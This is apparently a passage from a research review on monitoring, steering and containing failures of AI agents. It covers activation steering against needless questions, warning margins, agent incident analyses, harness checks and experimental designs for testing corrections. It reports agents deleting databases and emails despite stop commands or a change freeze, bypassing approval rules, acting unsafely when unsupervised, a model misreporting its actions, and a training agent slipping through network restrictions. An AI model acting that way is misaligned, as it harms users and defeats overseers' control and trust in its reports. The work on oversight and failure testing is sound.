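In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) studied an error closer to an agent's work. A user writes "Ship the Sam draft now", and the workspace contains exactly one draft for Sam, but the agent asks which draft the user means. The final action is usually right, but the user has had to answer an unnecessary question.

The test environment is deliberately simple. Each task is one line long, the workspace has three items, and the agent replies with either an action or a question. Every request comes in two versions with identical wording, one where the workspace makes the request clear and one where the request fits more than one item.

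A fixed rule replaces the human supervisor and is given the item each request refers to. Human annotators almost always agreed with the rule's verdicts, but the experiment used no real logs of human interventions. The method also requires models that ask unnecessary questions on some clear requests and act on others, and only five of 13 model families did both. Four of the five asked unnecessary questions on 84% to 90% of clear requests, and Phi-4 did so on 36%.

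The team trained two probes on the activations at the last token before the reply. One predicts whether the model will ask a question, and the other whether the request is really ambiguous. To steer, they used the first probe's direction d, scaled to length 1, and set the activations' position along it to a chosen value c:

h → h + (c − d·h)d

In the milder version, c is the average for runs where the model acted. The stronger version sets c beyond that average by the distance between the two groups. The table shows how often this made the model act instead of asking a needless question, on requests not used for training.

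| Model | Needless questions tested | Changed, milder push | Changed, stronger push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 74 | 20% | 97% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76 | 12% | 83% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 79 | 20% | 72% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 81 | 16% | 95% |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 75% | 100% |

Changing the activations along random directions had no effect at these layers, but the team tried this only with the milder method, which barely moves the activations along a random direction. The control therefore doesn't rule out that any equally strong push would correct the error. That is unlikely, though, because 95% of the full replies Qwen wrote under the stronger push acted on the correct item.

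Steering along the second probe's direction had almost no effect on whether the models asked questions. In four of the models, the activations showed that the request was clear even when the model asked about it. Strengthening that signal removed at most one of 74 questions in Qwen and none of 76 in Gemma. Steering the activations toward ambiguity added almost no questions, though this test had only 25 cases.

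Improving the agent's ability to recognise clear requests would be wasted effort for four of the five models, although its questions might lead a developer to try it. It might help Phi-4, whose signal was much closer to "ambiguous" when it asked than when it acted.

Both signals were easy to read, but only the one for the model's next action could be used to change that action. That may be because the reply has to begin with one of two fixed words, which gives the push a short path to the output. The effect also depended on the layer. In Qwen, the stronger push changed 97% of needless questions at layer 28, 23% at layer 24 and none at layer 20.

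### Steering only when the probes conflict

In a running agent, the software steers the model only if one of the two probes indicates that the request is clear and the other indicates that the model is about to ask a question. Zavattari and colleagues tested this on Qwen with 200 new requests in each of three repetitions, and total failures fell from 272 to 57. An instruction not to ask unnecessary questions made the software steer slightly more often in every repetition, although the team tested only one wording of the instruction.

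Steering also made the agent act on ambiguous requests without asking more often, which is a worse error than asking a needless question. The number of these errors rose from 19 to 28, out of about 300, while the number of needless questions fell by about 224. If acting without asking is more than about 25 times as bad as a needless question, the steering did more harm than good. That could easily be true for an agent that sends out drafts, because users can't always recall a document, which is worse than having to ignore a question.

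In Gemma, a different direction worked better. The team had computed it as a control, from the difference between activations under instructions to always ask and to never ask. With the same two probes deciding when to steer, steering along this direction cut the simulated supervisor's workload by 89%, compared with 63% for the direction of the probe that predicts questions. The control direction had no useful effect in Qwen.

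### Putting the correction into the weights

Steering needs extra software every time the model runs, so the team also tried to make the change permanent. They trained small additions to the model's weights on the supervisor's corrections. One version changed only the layers around the point where steering had worked, and the other changed every layer. To pass, a version had to cut the supervisor's interventions and workload by at least half. It also could not lose more than about a tenth of the legitimate questions, or drop more than five points on a test of general ability.

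| Model | Passed, located layers only | Passed, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Knowing which layers respond to steering helped with editing only in Qwen. In Gemma, editing those layers made the model stop asking questions altogether, even when it should have asked. Zavattari and colleagues wrote down a rule for predicting which kind of edit would succeed and later revised it, but both versions gave wrong predictions on new models. A developer would therefore have to try both kinds of edit and count how many legitimate questions the model still asks.

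The team fixed another failure by correcting the harness, without changing the model. In 45% to 67% of runs, agents asked a question, got the answer and then asked again. The harness hadn't shown them their own earlier question. Once it did, the failure disappeared in both models the team retested. Editing all layers of Qwen later brought the behaviour back in 9% to 15% of runs, even with the corrected harness.

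### Using a probe to change the text

A probe can also trigger a repair without any change to the activations. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced one of the earlier answers with a wrong one. A probe detected the replacement with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model. But among the problems with a planted error, it predicted which final answers the error would make wrong only about as well as chance, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53.

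They tested three responses to the probe's alarm:

- Reprompting tells the model to check its work.
- Replacing the prior step makes the model redo the previous answer and continue from the new one.
- Branch-and-pick generates four versions of the next step and keeps the one whose activations look least like an error to the probe.

The table gives the results by type of error for Qwen2.5-3B. Each cell shows rescued and then broken answers.

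| Planted error | Problems | Reprompt | Replace the prior step | Branch-and-pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 16 | 0 / 0 | 7 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Off by one | 13 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 0 |
| Ten times too large | 9 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 0 |
| Wrong operation, such as adding instead of multiplying | 16 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 4 | 1 / 0 |
| Wrong percentage, such as 80% instead of 20% | 11 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 4 | 0 / 1 |
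| Total | 65 | 0 / 0 | 21 / 16 | 4 / 1 |

Reprompting changed no outcomes here, although according to the paper's abstract it breaks about as many answers as it rescues. Goel and colleagues favour branch-and-pick because it breaks so few answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, branch-and-pick rescued four answers and broke none. But on Qwen, replacing the prior step had a net gain of five answers, compared with three for branch-and-pick. Both gains are small enough to be due to chance.

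Replacing the prior step worked best on wrong units and worst on wrong percentages, so a system that recognised the type of error might choose between repairs. Nobody has built such a classifier, and the pattern may not hold because there were only 9 to 16 problems of each type.

Recomputing the earlier step reduced the share of problems on which the probe raised an alarm about the planted error from almost 100% to between 32% and 39%, with no matching gain in accuracy. This is partly because most wrong answers had some other cause, which neither the probe nor the repair addressed. In ordinary mode, the models solved only 23% to 31% of the unaltered problems, and planting an error lowered that by at most eight points.

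Branch-and-pick also used about ten times as much computation. Its gains come from choosing different text, so they aren't evidence that changing the activations would have worked.

### Which outputs are within reach?

In each successful steering experiment, researchers tried to produce one particular output. A developer might also want to know the range of outputs the available interventions can produce. Kalman's rank tests can determine this for linear systems but not for language models. In *GENCTRL*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) propose definitions that apply to any generative model.

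They treat a conversation as a control process. At each turn t, the user's message u is the input, the model's reply x is the new state, and a program computes a measurement y from the reply, such as its length. The reachable set from a starting prompt x₀ is

R(x₀, t) = {y : some inputs u₀, …, u_{t−1} give y_t = y}

The controllable set contains the outputs reachable from every starting prompt or, in the practical version, from at least 90% of them. In the refund example, the correct refund is reachable if the right record is second on the list, but not if the database has no record of the order. If both states are common, the correct refund isn't in the controllable set.

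Nobody can calculate these sets from a model's weights, so Cheng and colleagues estimate them by sampling. They start from one prompt, try random inputs and record the outputs. If an output has probability p, the chance that m samples all miss it is (1 − p)^m. With N possible outputs, the chance of missing any output that common is at most N(1 − p)^m. To keep this below δ, they need

m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

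and at least N samples. For ten possible outputs, with p and δ both at 5%, that comes to 104. Anything rarer than p may go unnoticed.

They then repeat the procedure from k starting prompts and keep only the outputs that appeared from all of them. The formality test, which asked models for text with a given level of formality, used 61 starting prompts and 204 conversations from each. With 61 starting prompts, an output that is reachable from less than 90% of starting prompts has a less than 0.2% chance of being kept.

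The table shows the share of the desired range that was in the estimated controllable set after five turns. The first message included five examples, and the models always generated the most likely next token.

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of a given formality | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| String of 1 to 10 characters | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Sentence with a given average word length | 18% | 7% | 61% |
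| An even or odd number | 0% | 100% | 50% |

No model did well on every task, and success on one task didn't predict success on another. Without the examples, none of the three models could cover the full range of formality, even though the user's feedback gave the last attempt's score and the requested score. Larger Qwen models had larger controllable sets, but the largest, with 14 billion parameters, still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with an average of 0.33 for levels chosen at random.

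Controllability is different from following requests. SmolLM3 usually gave an even or odd number as requested, but its controllable set was empty because an output is excluded if even one of the 61 starting prompts never produces it. With random sampling, both even and odd numbers became controllable in all three models, although the models followed requests less accurately. Two image generators could produce every level of colour saturation, but the level they produced was almost unrelated to the level requested.

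The definitions allow steering as an input, but the experiments used only prompts, and none involved an agent with tools. The guarantees also depend on the inputs, starting prompts and measurements the researchers chose. Another kind of input might still produce an output that isn't in the set.

### What counts as a useful result?

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in their position paper, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, that research into models' internals should be judged by the decisions it makes possible outside that field. They rate a study by how precisely it describes an action and how well that action has been tested. Their checklist for researchers has six items: defining a problem, identifying who would act on the result, proposing an action, testing it, using realistic settings and measuring practical success.

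For actions that change a model's output, the paper proposes four criteria. The table applies them to the two steering studies.

| Criterion | Binding errors | Needless questions |
|---|---|---|
| Works better than prompting or fine-tuning | Not compared on the same test | Steering beat one prompt in Qwen; training all layers beat the located edit in four of five models |
| Acts on the parts of the model that cause the behaviour | Random pushes rescued far fewer errors | Random directions had no effect, but the team didn't try them at full strength |
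| Works in other settings | A fixed layer failed in four small models | The right layer and direction varied between models |
| Leaves other behaviour alone | Broke 3% to 36% of right answers | Lost few legitimate questions but caused more unwarranted actions |

Neither study used a realistic setting. The comparison with simpler methods is especially important because Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark, AxBench, on which prompting and fine-tuning often controlled models better than interpretability methods did. Some researchers object that nobody can predict which discoveries will be useful. Orgad and colleagues accept that exploratory work is necessary, and they don't argue that all research has to be useful immediately.

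### Conditions the successes share

In both steering studies, the correct output was one of a few options. In one, the right task word was in the prompt, and in the other, the agent could only ask or act. Steering had to change which option the model chose, but the model didn't have to work out anything new. This may be why the same approach did poorly on the medical exam questions that Liu tested. That is only a hypothesis, because none of these studies varied the number of options or the amount of reasoning while keeping everything else fixed. It also can't be the whole explanation, since a triage model has similarly few options.

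Both studies also changed the activations just before the model committed to an answer, and the first word or two settled the outcome. In Okcu and colleagues' grid task, where steering worked poorly, the model had already written out its reasoning. Steering may work better before a model has written much. This too is untested, but if it is true, steering is less useful for agents that reason at length before every action.

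There is better evidence that researchers have to find the right layer by experiment in each model. Probes could read the model's next action in layers where steering had no effect, and steering at a layer chosen without tuning often failed. Steering only when a probe raises an alarm also helps, as in Sadeghi and Becker's tests.

The largest gains were in models that failed on half or more of the prompts. Steering Qwen2.5-14B corrected 52% of its wrong answers and broke 6% of its right ones, a better ratio than in most of the weaker models. But by the threshold rule, steering with those rates helps only if the model fails more than about 10% of the time, and Qwen2.5-14B was just above that, at 11%. If a company's agent already handles 95% of refunds correctly, steering that corrects the same share of errors would have to break far fewer of the correct refunds to be worthwhile.

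## Is there time to act, and what remains possible when correction is not?

Steering has to happen while the model is still generating text. Most other interventions can wait until the text is finished, and some until just before the agent's action takes effect. Once the action has taken effect, a supervisor can only deal with the consequences.

### Four points at which someone can act

Suppose the shop's agent is about to refund the wrong Ana Ruiz.

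| Point | State of the refund | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| While the model generates tokens | The model has written half of the refund call. | Software can change the activations or the rest of the call. |
| After the text is complete | The harness has the whole call as text. | The harness can discard it, ask for another version or show it to a second model. |
| Before the tool call runs | The harness has extracted the order number, amount and card. | The harness can check them against the database, refuse the call or hold it for an employee. |
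| After the tool call runs | The €40 has left the shop's account. | The shop can ask the bank or the stranger to return it. |

Nothing outside the harness changes until the tool call runs, even if prompting can no longer stop the model from choosing the wrong refund. Streamed text is an exception, because the customer reads the reply as it is written, before the harness has a finished text to check.

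*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) includes auditing after the fact among the main ways of overseeing agents. An audit can find the wrong refund, but only after the money has been sent.

A company that uses a model through an online service can't probe or steer the model's activations, because the service returns text and the activations stay on the provider's servers. The company can still act at the other three points, because its own harness receives the text and runs the tools. It has fewer of these options if the provider also runs the tools, for example when a hosted agent searches the web and returns only its conclusions.

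Even a company with its own harness may lack the records it needs to monitor its agents. In *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, Partnership on AI found that the frameworks developers use to build agents don't consistently produce these records.

### Commitment, collapse and the warning margin

Ruddell studied whether a model shows signs of an error early enough for someone to act while it is still generating. The preprint uses three terms:

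- Commitment is the token at which the direction of the output becomes settled.
- Collapse is the later point after which no intervention can redirect the output.
- The warning margin is the number of tokens between the first reliable warning and commitment.

If the margin is zero, Ruddell calls the error a silent commitment failure.

In the main example, the model has to take 8, double it, subtract 4, and multiply by the number of steps taken so far. Ruddell counts three steps, which gives 12 × 3 = 36. To produce an error on demand, Ruddell added a misleading definition that counts reading the problem as a step, and told the model to multiply by 4. Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B-Instruct both did so and answered 48.

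Ruddell used a detector that tracked how each model's activations moved from token to token. In Phi-3, the signal jumped at token 37 and the model committed to the wrong answer at token 94, which gave 57 tokens of warning. Mistral committed at token 10 with no warning. There was also no warning in Llama-3.2-3B, the only other model suitable for this test.

These results come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. Ruddell then ran Phi-3 on the problem 50 times with random sampling. The share of runs with a warning fell from 100% to 34% (17 of 50), although those warnings came about 58 tokens ahead. Of the 48 runs that reached collapse, 31 had no warning. The 100% figure is weak evidence, because greedy decoding repeats the same output for the same prompt and Ruddell doesn't report the number of trials.

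A margin of 57 tokens lasts one to two seconds on a consumer graphics card and 0.3 to 0.6 seconds in a data centre. Ruddell estimates that blocking a pending tool call takes about 0.05 seconds, inserting a correction 0.2 seconds, and consulting a small second model 0.5 seconds, so the second model might answer too late in a fast data centre. But software that controls generation can pause it for as long as the second model, or even a person, needs.

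### Ruddell's four regimes

Ruddell combines the warning signal with a test of whether a correction works, and gives advice for each combination of model and task.

| | A correction works | No correction works |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives a warning | **Governable:** monitor the run and correct it automatically. | **Monitor only:** require human approval, or block actions, before any tool runs. |
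| The model gives no warning | **Steer blind:** have an outside system verify consequential actions. | **Ungovernable:** use another model, add outside verification, or don't let the model act alone on this task. |

The corrections were inserted instructions, such as a required format or a reminder to check for contradictions. Phi-3 and Mistral-7B-Instruct reached correction rates of up to 100%, counting only the trials where they followed the required format. Ruddell therefore rated Phi-3 "governable" under greedy decoding and Mistral "steer blind". Nobody had tested corrections on Llama, and no model fit either of the other two regimes.

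The advice is reasonable even if the measurements turn out to be wrong. With a steer-blind model, the only option is to act without waiting for a warning. But the table covers only warnings from inside the model. If Mistral silently commits to refunding the wrong customer, the shop's harness can still compare the order numbers before the payment runs. Ruddell writes that most of the tested models leave no window for catching an error before the agent acts. That claim is too strong for mistakes that an outside check can find.

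The measurements are best treated as preliminary. Ruddell is the sole author and founded SnailSafe.ai, which sells assessments based on this method. The largest model tested had 7 billion parameters. The detector's formulas are available only on request, and readers can't tell from the published numbers how it works. For instance, Ruddell sets the alarm at four times a baseline, but the "trajectory tension" in Phi-3's wrong answer was only 1.8 times that in its right one.

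The prompt also told the model to make the errors, so Phi-3's signal may reflect a conflict between that instruction and the model's own arithmetic. An agent that opens the wrong customer record by mistake has no such conflict, so the signal might not appear. Ruddell also leaves the trade-off between missed errors and false alarms to later work.

The reported margins don't all measure the same thing. Ruddell defines the margin as ending at commitment, but the 58-token average is measured to collapse, which is supposed to come later.

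Ruddell also claims that pretraining fixes the signal, so developers can't add it afterwards. On another arithmetic problem, Phi-3's signal was 68 times as strong when the prompt forced a wrong answer. In the base version of Mistral it was only 1.3 times as strong, and two rounds of light fine-tuning left that ratio close to 1. Those two kinds of fine-tuning didn't create the signal in Mistral, but Phi-3's signal may have come from instruction training, because the tested version had already been through it and Ruddell didn't test an earlier one.

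### How people ran out of options

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure. Four of those kinds concern what people could do after something went wrong. In the low-autonomy incidents, a person took part in each step, while in the high-autonomy ones the agent led and people delegated, approved or watched.

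| What happened | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| The failure was visible, but there was no real chance to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Someone tried to stop the agent or hand over to a person, and failed | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| The people affected couldn't undo the action or get a remedy | 42 | 22 | 20 |

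An incident can appear in more than one row. The counts don't show how common each kind of failure is, because the databases contain only publicly reported cases, and companies rarely publicise mistakes they catch internally. Incidents in the second row are concentrated at high autonomy partly because of the definitions, since someone who takes part in every step usually has a chance to object.

A coding agent running in the Cursor editor deleted the production database of the company PocketOS, along with all its backups, in about nine seconds. A monitor could have detected the deletion at once, but no employee could have responded in time. The agent had used an access token that was issued for managing domain names but also allowed deletion. A token limited to managing domain names would have prevented the loss without any monitor.

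In another case, a director of alignment at Meta watched OpenClaw, a personal-assistant agent, start deleting her emails. She sent stop commands from her phone, but the agent kept going until she reached her computer and ended the process. By then it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. She had detected the failure early enough that a working stop command would have limited the loss.

Wang and colleagues found that when people did regain control, they usually did so from outside the conversation with the agent. A model can fail to follow instructions given in the conversation. Replit's coding agent, for example, deleted a live database even though its user had declared a freeze on all changes. A harness that blocks deletion commands doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

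Approval steps can also be missing or fail. At one financial firm, an agent exported 45,000 customer records without needing approval, and the log recorded the export only after the data had left. Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule requiring two people to approve changes. The agent took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Other approval steps become less effective because the people approving stop looking closely.

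### Stakes and reversibility

A company can't hold every action for approval, so it has to choose which ones. Partnership on AI's September 2025 report on real-time detection bases this choice on three factors: the stakes, how reversible the action is, and what the agent's design allows it to do. Handling health data or changing critical code has high stakes, while scheduling and summarising usually have low ones. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions needs closer monitoring than one with a fixed workflow, because its failures can be subtler and spread further.

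Partnership on AI recommends controls before actions, during them and across steps, because no single control catches everything. The shop could let its agent change delivery addresses freely and log the changes, because an employee can change an address back until the parcel leaves. The shop would hold refunds above a certain amount.

Whether an action can be undone also depends on how the company has built its tools. When a user asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear one project's cache, the agent deleted the whole drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. If the agent's only delete command had moved files to the bin, the same mistake would have been easy to undo. A shop that waits an hour before sending each refund has an hour to cancel it.

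Some effects can't be designed away like this. Another agent was exploring a gym's booking system and removed a stranger from a waitlist. When its user asked it to undo the removal, it reported that it couldn't restore the stranger's place.

### When the request has no safe version

An agent can also contain a failure itself by declining to act or suggesting an alternative. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) tested whether 20 models do this, using 1,249 test cases edited from 157 records of agents at work. Each case stops at one of two points, and the model must supply the next thought and action.

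The risk trigger is the point where information about the danger first appears. The second point is just before the agent would carry out the harmful action. In one smart-home task, the agent has to switch off devices. At the trigger, the test is whether the model recognises that some must stay on. By the second point, the agent has retrieved the list of devices, and the model has to use it to leave the refrigerator and security camera on.

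Call the actions that fulfil the request F and the actions that avoid the danger S. In about half of the cases, at least one action belongs to both sets, so the agent can do the job safely. In the others, the sets don't overlap:

F ∩ S = ∅

The agent then has to warn, ask, refuse or propose an alternative. The table gives the share of unsafe actions, combining both cut-off points.

| Models | A safe way exists | No safe way exists |
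|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | 5–7% | 27–40% |
| General open-weight models | 12–22% | 58–83% |

All 20 models did worse when there was no safe way to do the task. A model that refused every request would never act unsafely, but it would be useless in the half of cases where the task could be done safely. Frontier models rarely refused in those cases. When there was no safe way, they most often proposed an alternative, while the open-weight models more often carried out the request.

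Recognising the danger didn't always prevent unsafe actions, as Tang and colleagues had also found. When Llama-3.1-8B described the future harm in its reasoning, about half of its actions were still unsafe.

The most useful result for designing a harness comes from cases that Shang and colleagues edited so that nobody could review the action before it took effect. Of 86 responses that had been safe before the edit, 45 (52%) became unsafe. When the edit instead made the action affect more people or files, 14 of 78 safe responses (18%) became unsafe. In one example, models had withheld customers' personal data until someone confirmed that it could be shared outside the company. When the user approved the sharing in advance and then became unavailable, the models sent it.

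Removing an approval step may therefore also make the agent itself less cautious. But part of the effect could come from the scoring, because the same deletion request can count as safe if a person has to confirm it and unsafe if the system carries it out immediately.

A panel of three language models judged which actions were unsafe. In a validation test of 84 actions, a larger panel agreed with human reviewers 79% of the time. The test also covers only the next action in a run started by another agent, so it doesn't show whether a model would have got into that situation or found a way out later. Still, with rates of at least 27% even in the best group, a company shouldn't rely on the agent to stop itself.

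### Is detection without correction worthless?

Detecting a failure can be useful even when nobody can turn the run into a success. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refunds of €40 each, gets 50 wrong, and can't repair any of them. Naagarajan and Streif's combined monitor would correctly flag about 32 of the wrong refunds and falsely flag about 95 others, and the harness would hold every flagged refund for an employee.

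This keeps about €1,300 from going to strangers, even if the employee never finds the right customer. The shop saves money as long as each held refund costs it less than about €10 in wages and delay. If only ten refunds in 1,000 are wrong, that limit falls below €2.50. A shop that pays €5 for each check would then lose money by acting on the alarms, so the objection is right in that case.

Some companies might prefer to restrict what the agent can do instead of monitoring it. The narrower token in the PocketOS case is a good argument for restrictions. But Srikumar points out in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* that restrictions work only against failures someone has predicted, and monitoring is for the others.

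A detected failure leaves several options besides correcting it, each with its own cost.

| Option | What the shop does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The harness refuses the refund call. | The customer gets no refund, even if the alarm was false. |
| Escalate | The harness holds the call until an employee decides. | The shop pays for the employee's time, and customers wait. Too many alarms make the checks careless. |
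| Stop | The harness ends the run. | The shop loses the work done so far, and may be left with a cancelled order and no refund. |
| Change the model | Another model handles this kind of refund. | The shop has to test the new model and may pay more for each run. |
| Don't deploy | Employees handle all refunds from the partner site. | The shop also gives up the refunds that the agent would have handled correctly. |

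A program has time to block an action or stop the run in the moments before a tool call runs. Changing the model and not deploying are decisions about a whole kind of task. They require enough evidence beforehand that the failures are too frequent or too harmful, but no alarm during the run.

All of these options also require paying for monitoring or testing. Partnership on AI warns that a monitoring system can cost about as much as running the agent.

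### A model that OpenAI held back

Developers can also act on a detected problem before any customer uses the model. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests, GPT-6.1 Astra didn't accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back.

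The public evidence for this is limited. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the original news report didn't identify them. Outsiders therefore can't judge how large the problem was or whether a lesser measure, such as approval before each tool call, would have been enough.

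Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra meant giving up improvements. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope and still have it push through obstacles. At that point OpenAI had detected the regression but still had to investigate its cause.

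GPT-6.1 Astra never came out. OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, about seven weeks after the announcement, according to The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the delay was meant to give time to establish stronger safeguards. It gives no test results on whether the new model stays within its scope or reports its actions accurately, so it is unclear whether OpenAI corrected the problem or mainly contained it. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded monitoring and tightened the filters for dangerous requests, both forms of containment, because of the new models' risk levels.

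Withholding a model from release protects customers, but the developer still runs it internally. In September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got through a gap in the company's network restrictions. OpenAI stopped that run and paused training of its most capable models. Bloomberg reports that the company resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access.

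## How can one test whether a failure is correctable?

To choose between correcting a failure and containing it, a company has to know how often the correction would work. It usually can't learn this from its records of past runs.

Suppose the shop's harness warns the agent whenever the monitor's score is above 0.6. The log contains 100 of these flagged runs, and 30 ended in a correct refund. Without the warning, the same 100 runs could have produced any number of correct refunds from 0 to 100. The warning may therefore have raised the success rate by as much as 30 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 70. A longer log would not narrow this range, because it would still contain no flagged runs without a warning.

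The log of every run leaves out what would have happened under an alternative action. Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers can identify the intervention advantage from ordinary logs only with extra assumptions. Lin and colleagues likewise conclude that researchers have to apply interventions and record what happens.

### Three ways to get the missing outcome

| Design | What the developer does | What it identifies | Main cost |
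|---|---|---|---|
| Paired runs | Runs each task with and without the intervention | The average effect of the whole system, including the monitor's timing | Two full runs per task |
| Replay with branching | Restores one state and tries each action from it | The effect of one action from that state | An environment that can go back, plus the extra branches |
| Randomised live use | Lets chance decide which flagged runs get the intervention | The average effect on flagged runs in real conditions | Many runs, some of which get the worse action |

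Paired runs are the easiest test to set up. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) used them in *The Intervention Paradox*, a version of their paper on the failure critic. Paired runs show whether to switch the critic on, but if it interrupts a run three times, they don't show which interruption mattered.

The average effect can also hide gains on some problems and losses on others. Jin and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 instructions distilled from earlier runs on maths problems. Accuracy rose by 6.6 points on 53 problems that shared a recurring correct answer option and fell by 4.9 points on the other 71, so the average effect was almost zero.

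Branching can separate such cases, but a single run per branch can give misleading results. If two actions each have an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of them succeeds 75% of the time. Picking the better branch afterwards therefore shows a gain of 25 percentage points, although neither action is better. Zhang and colleagues note that this effect inflates their regret figures but cancels out when they compare two controllers on the same branches.

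Random sampling causes a similar problem in *Bridge Evidence* (2026), a study of search agents. The method deletes one of ten documents from a search result, keeps everything before it identical, and attributes any later difference to the missing document. That attribution is valid only if the agent would have behaved identically had the document stayed in, so with random sampling each branch needs several runs. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) addresses the case where a limited budget lets developers observe only a fraction of the branches.

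In live use, the harness can draw a random number when the monitor first flags a run and keep to the chosen action from then on. If it intervenes in run i with probability π_i, an estimate of the average effect over n flagged runs is

effect = (1/n) Σ [A_i Y_i / π_i − (1 − A_i) Y_i / (1 − π_i)]

where A_i is 1 if the harness intervened and 0 if it didn't, and Y_i is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. Dividing by the probabilities lets the shop intervene more often on expensive refunds without biasing the estimate, as long as both actions remain possible.

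With this design, the shop would need about 290 flagged runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 20% to 30%. It also wouldn't learn how many runs the intervention broke that would otherwise have succeeded. Per 100 runs, a ten-point rise could mean the intervention rescued ten and broke none, or rescued 30 and broke 20.

### Why the agent has to run again after an edit

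Editing a finished transcript can't show whether a correction would have helped the agent recover. Suppose a developer takes the run that refunded the wrong Ana Ruiz, replaces the wrong record with the right one, and asks a judge whether the run now succeeds. The judge still can't see how the agent would have responded to the right record, because the later steps, including the refund to the stranger's card, were its response to the wrong one.

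Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, measure how often an agent overcomes a fault without help. They give agents questions that need several searches and put a known fault, such as a changed name in a document, into one search step. The agent then chooses its remaining searches and writes an answer. The recovery score is the share of these runs that still end with the right answer. It estimates the value of letting the agent continue, which an intervention has to improve on.

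When the faults were changed facts, agents recovered in 71% of runs with the fault in the first search, 70% with it in the second and 27% with it in the third. The drop may have little to do with the fault's position. The 27% comes from only 48 runs, all on one of the two question sets. Another test on that set used a different search method and faults such as empty or irrelevant search results, and agents recovered in 82%, 84% and 82% of runs for the first, second and third searches.

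The software changed only the copy in the agent's run, so the original documents stayed correct and an agent could recover by searching again. If the shop's database contained the wrong price, another search would return the same error.

Pothuru and colleagues have not yet run a control in which the agent resumes with nothing changed, so some of the failures may be due to random sampling. They also have not compared live edits with edited transcripts on the same runs. The argument against editing transcripts doesn't depend on that comparison, but without it the size of the error that editing transcripts introduces is unknown.

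They also tried to locate each fault by repairing one search at a time, starting with the first. When the changed facts were in the second search, this method identified that search in 59% of 51 failed runs if the later steps were held fixed, but in only 14% if the agent continued from the repair. This is likely because an agent restarted from the first search also redoes the second, with clean documents. A successful restart therefore shows that the failure is correctable from that point, even if the fault came later.

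### When the environment can't go back

Much of an agent's work only reads information. In the refund example, nothing changes until the payment, so the shop can save the run after the database search and separately try a warning, a restart and a handoff from that point. The harness blocks the payment in every branch, and the shop compares each proposed refund with the correct one. This doesn't test anything that happens after the payment, such as whether the bank can recall it.

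If an agent working in a shop has to change something before the test ends, the test needs a simulated shop. Recorded tool responses aren't enough, because an agent that changes course may make calls that nobody recorded.

If the shop has no simulation, it can run the randomised test on live refunds, but it shouldn't let the agent send money when the order numbers don't match. It can hold the payment in both groups and randomise only the next step, such as a warning or a handoff to an employee. This compares two ways of completing the refund without exposing anyone to the known mistake.

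If even that is impossible, a fixed warning threshold allows a limited comparison, called a regression discontinuity design. With a threshold of 0.6, a run that scores 0.59 and one that scores 0.61 are probably much alike, but only the second gets a warning. If nothing else changes at the threshold, the jump in success rate there estimates the warning's effect on runs that score close to 0.6, but not on a run that scores 0.95.

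Software can also predict which steps matter without replaying anything. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) does this, but its labels come from deterministic replays that removed one event at a time. The paper states that a correction or a change of route would give different labels, and that its result concerns observability, not control. Such a tool can suggest where to test an intervention, but its predictions should be kept distinct from test results. The template in *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that use tools, has a field for this, which marks each alternative branch as "executed", "validated" or "estimated".

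### Controls for a claim of correction

A run that succeeds after an intervention may have succeeded for another reason. Four checks rule out the most common ones.

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Resume from the same state without a repair | The run only needed another try. |
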